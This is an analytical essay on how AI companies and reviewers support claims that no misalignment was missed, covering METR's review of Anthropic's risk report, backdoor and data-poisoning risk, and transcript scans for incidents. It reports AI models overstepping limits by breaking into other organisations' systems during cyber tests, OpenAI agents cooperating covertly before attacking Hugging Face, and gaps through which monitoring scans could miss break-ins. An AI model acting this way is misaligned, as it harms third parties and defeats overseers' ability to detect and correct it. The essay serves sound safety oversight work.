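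METR's October review of the misalignment section was more limited than its March review. In March, Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and some of the answers led METR to drop an objection or treat it as less serious. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions during that process.

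Reviewers who have only the report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it presents. They can't find a transcript that the company overlooked, and they have to trust that it hasn't left out anything important. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi calls the August edition a moderately positive update if one presumes that Anthropic isn't silently omitting the worst.

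### Claims about planted misalignment and unlisted risks

The August claim most relevant to planted triggers is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic makes this a separate claim because the arguments about covert capabilities mostly concern models that become misaligned by accident. It argues that an attacker would struggle to insert a capable backdoor undetected and that few people would have a motive to engineer a catastrophe.

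The first reason is about opportunity, so records of who could change the data and weights would support it better than a search of the finished model that found nothing. Anthropic had acknowledged in February and April that it couldn't definitively rule out data poisoning or other deliberate corruption of its training.

The second reason applies best to attackers who would suffer from the catastrophe too. It is less convincing for an attacker who wants private control over a widely used model and doesn't intend a catastrophe, though that attacker's backdoor could still lead to one. Together the two reasons may justify the word "low", but not the claim that the models contain no planted triggers, which Anthropic doesn't make.

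In the August report, the company also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that the eight routes to catastrophe it examines cover the important ones. The company recently left a risk off a different list, which gives some reason for caution. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the February report had not considered that the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers could be a source of risk, and the filters on those platforms turned out to be off.

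Anthropic retroactively revised its February rating from "very low" to "low" and inferred an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This response was sound, because a newly discovered gap is evidence about how many others the original list missed.

### Comparable statements from DeepMind, OpenAI and METR

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the model lacked the abilities to cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, so it didn't need a search that could find a hidden goal. But that argument relies on tests that the model failed. Those tests are also searches that found nothing, in this case for a skill, and they are open to the same problem that Anthropic had with Subversion Strategy.

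DeepMind's conclusion depends on the abilities being absent. If they turned out to be present, Anthropic would lose most of its evidence against hidden goals but could still point to its safeguards, although those would also be less reliable against a model that is good at hiding.

In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A month later, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported newly public details, including that the agents had been communicating and cooperating covertly before the attack. The first account did not mention cooperation, so a reader who treated it as complete might have concluded that there had been none. Investigators add to first accounts of incidents as they learn more, so the absence of a detail from one does not show that it didn't happen.

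METR has made absence claims of its own. In a note on its security, METR (2026) wrote that it had done an initial scan of its evaluations and "currently" had no evidence that any agent had hacked third parties during them. This is a report of what a search found, and the words "initial" and "currently" show that the result may change. To judge how much the scan shows, a reader would need to know how many runs it covered and what it looked for. In the same note, METR makes a stronger claim, that it believes no sensitive information was accessed in two attacks by outsiders. It cites a thorough investigation with its security consultants. Because this claim is about what happened, later evidence could prove it wrong.

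### Three incidents, then four

Anthropic's own count of break-ins shows how such a scan can change. On July 30, 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes three searches:

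| Transcripts searched | Result | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| About 141,000 in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet | Three incidents | There were at least three |
| A set that the first search had missed | A fourth incident, from January 2026 | There were at least four, and the first list of transcripts was incomplete |
| About 481 million, from a much wider range of work | The same four, and "no other cases of similar or worse severity" | Other cases this severe are unlikely in these transcripts, provided the scan would have recognised them |

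In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a congressman from Texas, members of Congress asked which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. They would be the only ones if the list contained every run with internet access and the scan had recognised every incident on it. The list was incomplete because Anthropic had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent's search, which missed some of the relevant transcripts. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR.

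On August 31, 2026, Anthropic still referred in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* to the three incidents it had reported in July. That wording remained true after a fourth incident came to light because it describes only what Anthropic had reported, whereas "there were three incidents" would have been false.

The largest search first looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. It did not review the other 472 million, so the search would have missed any serious break-in that left none of those signs. It is plausible that every serious break-in left one, since a model usually needs an address to reach another computer. A reviewer would still want to know whether the first stage catches unusual routes, such as the DNS lookups in the OpenAI case.

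Checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts by hand would not rule out a large number of missed incidents. If reviewers read 3,000 and found no incident, the rule of three would limit the rate to 1 in 1,000, which still allows about 472,000 transcripts with incidents. The justification for relying on the first stage has to come from how break-ins work, or from planting transcripts of different kinds of break-in to see whether the scan flags them.

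The scan did find all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many animals live in an area. If one search finds $n_1$ incidents, a second finds $n_2$ and they have $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{4 \times 4}{4} = 4$$

This is the best argument that no others exist. But the estimate assumes that the large scan would find incidents the earlier searches missed as easily as those they caught. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner, and Anthropic designed the large scan after it knew about them. Even if the four incidents were independent tests of the scan, finding all four would show with 95% confidence only that it finds at least 47% of incidents like these.

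Anthropic's wording for the last result is appropriately narrow. "No other cases of similar or worse severity" doesn't exclude milder ones, and Anthropic describes which transcripts it searched. It included everything from its own security-testing team but only "many" of its non-cyber evaluations. Anthropic also notes that it left out an incident the UK AI Security Institute had reported from the institute's own tests of Mythos 5, so at least one other serious case was already known outside the transcripts Anthropic searched.

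The fourth incident is also relevant to the February report, because it involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It doesn't contradict the conclusion about coherent goals. On August 31, Anthropic attributed the three incidents then known to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and the February report had already described related overeager behaviour. But the transcript had existed since January, and nobody at Anthropic identified the break-in until August.

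The model didn't have to hide anything for that to happen. Claim 3 in the February report, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding a misaligned goal, covers only one way an assessment can miss something. To get from "we found no evidence" to "we would have found it", Anthropic also has to show that it looked at the right transcripts and would have recognised what they contained.
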